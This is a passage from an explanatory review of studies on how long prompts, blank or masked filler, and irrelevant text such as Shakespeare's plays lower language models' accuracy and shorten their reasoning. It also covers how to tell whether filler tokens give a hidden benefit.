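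Some of the loss came from how the models responded. With longer prompts, they more often declined to answer, which counted as wrong, and some increasingly favoured "False". When told to reason first, some gave the answer before the reasoning, and they more often left one of the facts out of the reasoning. Written reasoning usually raised accuracy by about the same amount at every length, so it didn't stop the decline. The exceptions were GPT-4, which reasoning helped more on longer prompts, and Gemini Pro, which was less accurate with reasoning on long prompts.

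### Blank and hidden text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to add length without adding distraction. They divided each problem into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens between them. In one task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question is what three of them add up to.

The first experiment used essays as the added text. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 97% of the MMLU problems word for word, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. So the model could still find the problems but had more trouble solving them.

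Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and also tried putting the blank space before the evidence. In a further test, they masked the added tokens, so that the model couldn't attend to them but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 added tokens. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

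| Model and task | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks before the evidence | Masked tokens between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums of variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, sums of variables | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
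| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Moving the blanks in front of the evidence more than halved Llama's accuracy loss on the sums, so distance explains much of that loss. On MMLU, the move made almost no difference. Llama could have used the blanks to work on the problem only when they came after its description, so the similar losses provide no evidence that it did, although a small benefit could have offset the harm from the greater distance.

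The model could not attend to the masked tokens, so they contributed nothing to computing the answer, yet accuracy still fell. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu reproduced the masked result on MMLU with two other models but disputes the conclusion, because masking itself can lower accuracy. In the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96 to 99% when the neutral text was visible and 48 to 54% when the same text was masked. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and the model never encounters such a gap in training.

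Blank space has a similar problem. Liu compared four versions of MMLU prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a length of 4,096 tokens for the three longer ones:

| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space did by far the most harm here, although Du and colleagues had chosen it as the least distracting material. The accuracy losses they measured are therefore probably due to both length and very unusual input. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length itself may still matter at 30,000 tokens.

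The blanks mostly reduced accuracy less in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blanks between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. But a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

### Longer prompts, shorter reasoning

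Reasoning models also lose accuracy when a prompt contains irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added an unrelated document to GPQA Diamond questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. One possible reason is that the models write less reasoning.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", before each of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five models tested wrote less reasoning and scored lower.

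| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

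Gemini's loss is only ten problems and could be chance. On the easier MATH-500 problems, even a few hundred distracting tokens cut the length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by about 50%. Rodionov and colleagues also had Gemma and gpt-oss attempt each of 30 olympiad problems 50 times, with and without the plays. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems.

To check that the prompt was responsible, they took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. The existing reasoning was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

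The model shortened its reasoning mainly by checking less. Its average reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 3,421 to 2,375 tokens, but its first candidate answer came only about 100 tokens earlier, so more than 90% of the reduction came after that answer.

Input length can therefore affect accuracy by changing how much content the model writes later, though this need not lower accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that putting 15 questions in one prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 2,973 to 689 tokens per question with little effect on accuracy.

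Shorter reasoning does not explain all of the lost accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma check the reasoning it had written after the plays, its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the plays before the check, accuracy rose to 71.8%, so the irrelevant text had made the check less effective.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning on MATH-500 by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the same addition shortened its reasoning by only 2% but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, so restoring the length recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

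### How these tests differ from filler tests

The losses don't contradict the gains from filler, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Added text | Where it goes | Can it draw on the question? | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* | Counting to between 30 and 3,000 | After the question | Yes | No |
| Brauer and colleagues | Up to 500 dots, numbers or letters | After the question | Yes | No |
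| Levy and colleagues | Up to about 2,750 tokens of prose | Around the facts | In two of three tasks | With and without |
| Du and colleagues | Up to 30,000 tokens of essays or blanks | Usually between evidence and question | No, only on the evidence | Yes for the sums, no for MMLU |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Usually 64,000 tokens of plays | Before the problem | No | Yes |

In filler tests, the lengths that help are mostly tens or hundreds of tokens, where the harm from added length is probably small. These tests also keep the text of the problem together, while Levy and colleagues often separated a problem's facts and Du and colleagues separated the evidence from the question.

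The position of the extra text also limits how much it can help. A model can't use text before the question to work out the answer, and it can use blanks between the evidence and the question only for general preparation. In the task with 50 variables, the blanks come before the question specifies which three to add, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

The tasks differ too. A short arithmetic expression contains little to search through, so attending to the relevant text may matter less than having room to calculate. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can already get more computation that way, and added text can lead it to write less reasoning. A test that adds filler and allows reasoning should therefore also report how much reasoning the model wrote.

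### What a net effect of zero can show

If filler leaves accuracy unchanged, it has no practical benefit for that model, task and length. The margin of error also limits how large an undetected net gain could be. But the result doesn't show that the model did no useful work at the extra positions, because the added length may have lowered accuracy by as much as that work raised it.

Counting the answers that changed in each direction measures the filler's effect but doesn't explain it. Estimating a hidden benefit requires a condition in which the filler does the same harm but cannot help. Suppose a model scores 50% without filler, 50% with filler after the question and 44% with the same filler before it. Having the question available during the filler might then add six points. This estimate assumes that the filler does equal harm in both places, but Du and colleagues' results show that the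 harm can depend on placement.

The larger the loss in accuracy from extra length, the larger the benefit it could hide. With 30,000 blanks, small models can lose 20 points or more, which could easily hide a gain of five. Short filler is less likely to hide a large gain. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from ellipses on any of eight tests. If there was a hidden benefit, it must have closely matched the loss on most of those tests. It is more likely that their model didn't use the extra positions.

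A net gain is easier to interpret, because if the added length also did some harm, its benefit must have been larger than the measured gain, whether that benefit came from computation or from a prompt effect. In Greenblatt's test on competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5.4 points from counting to 100 but only 2.4 from counting to 3,000. If the longer filler helped at least as much as the shorter one, it also lowered accuracy by at least three points more.
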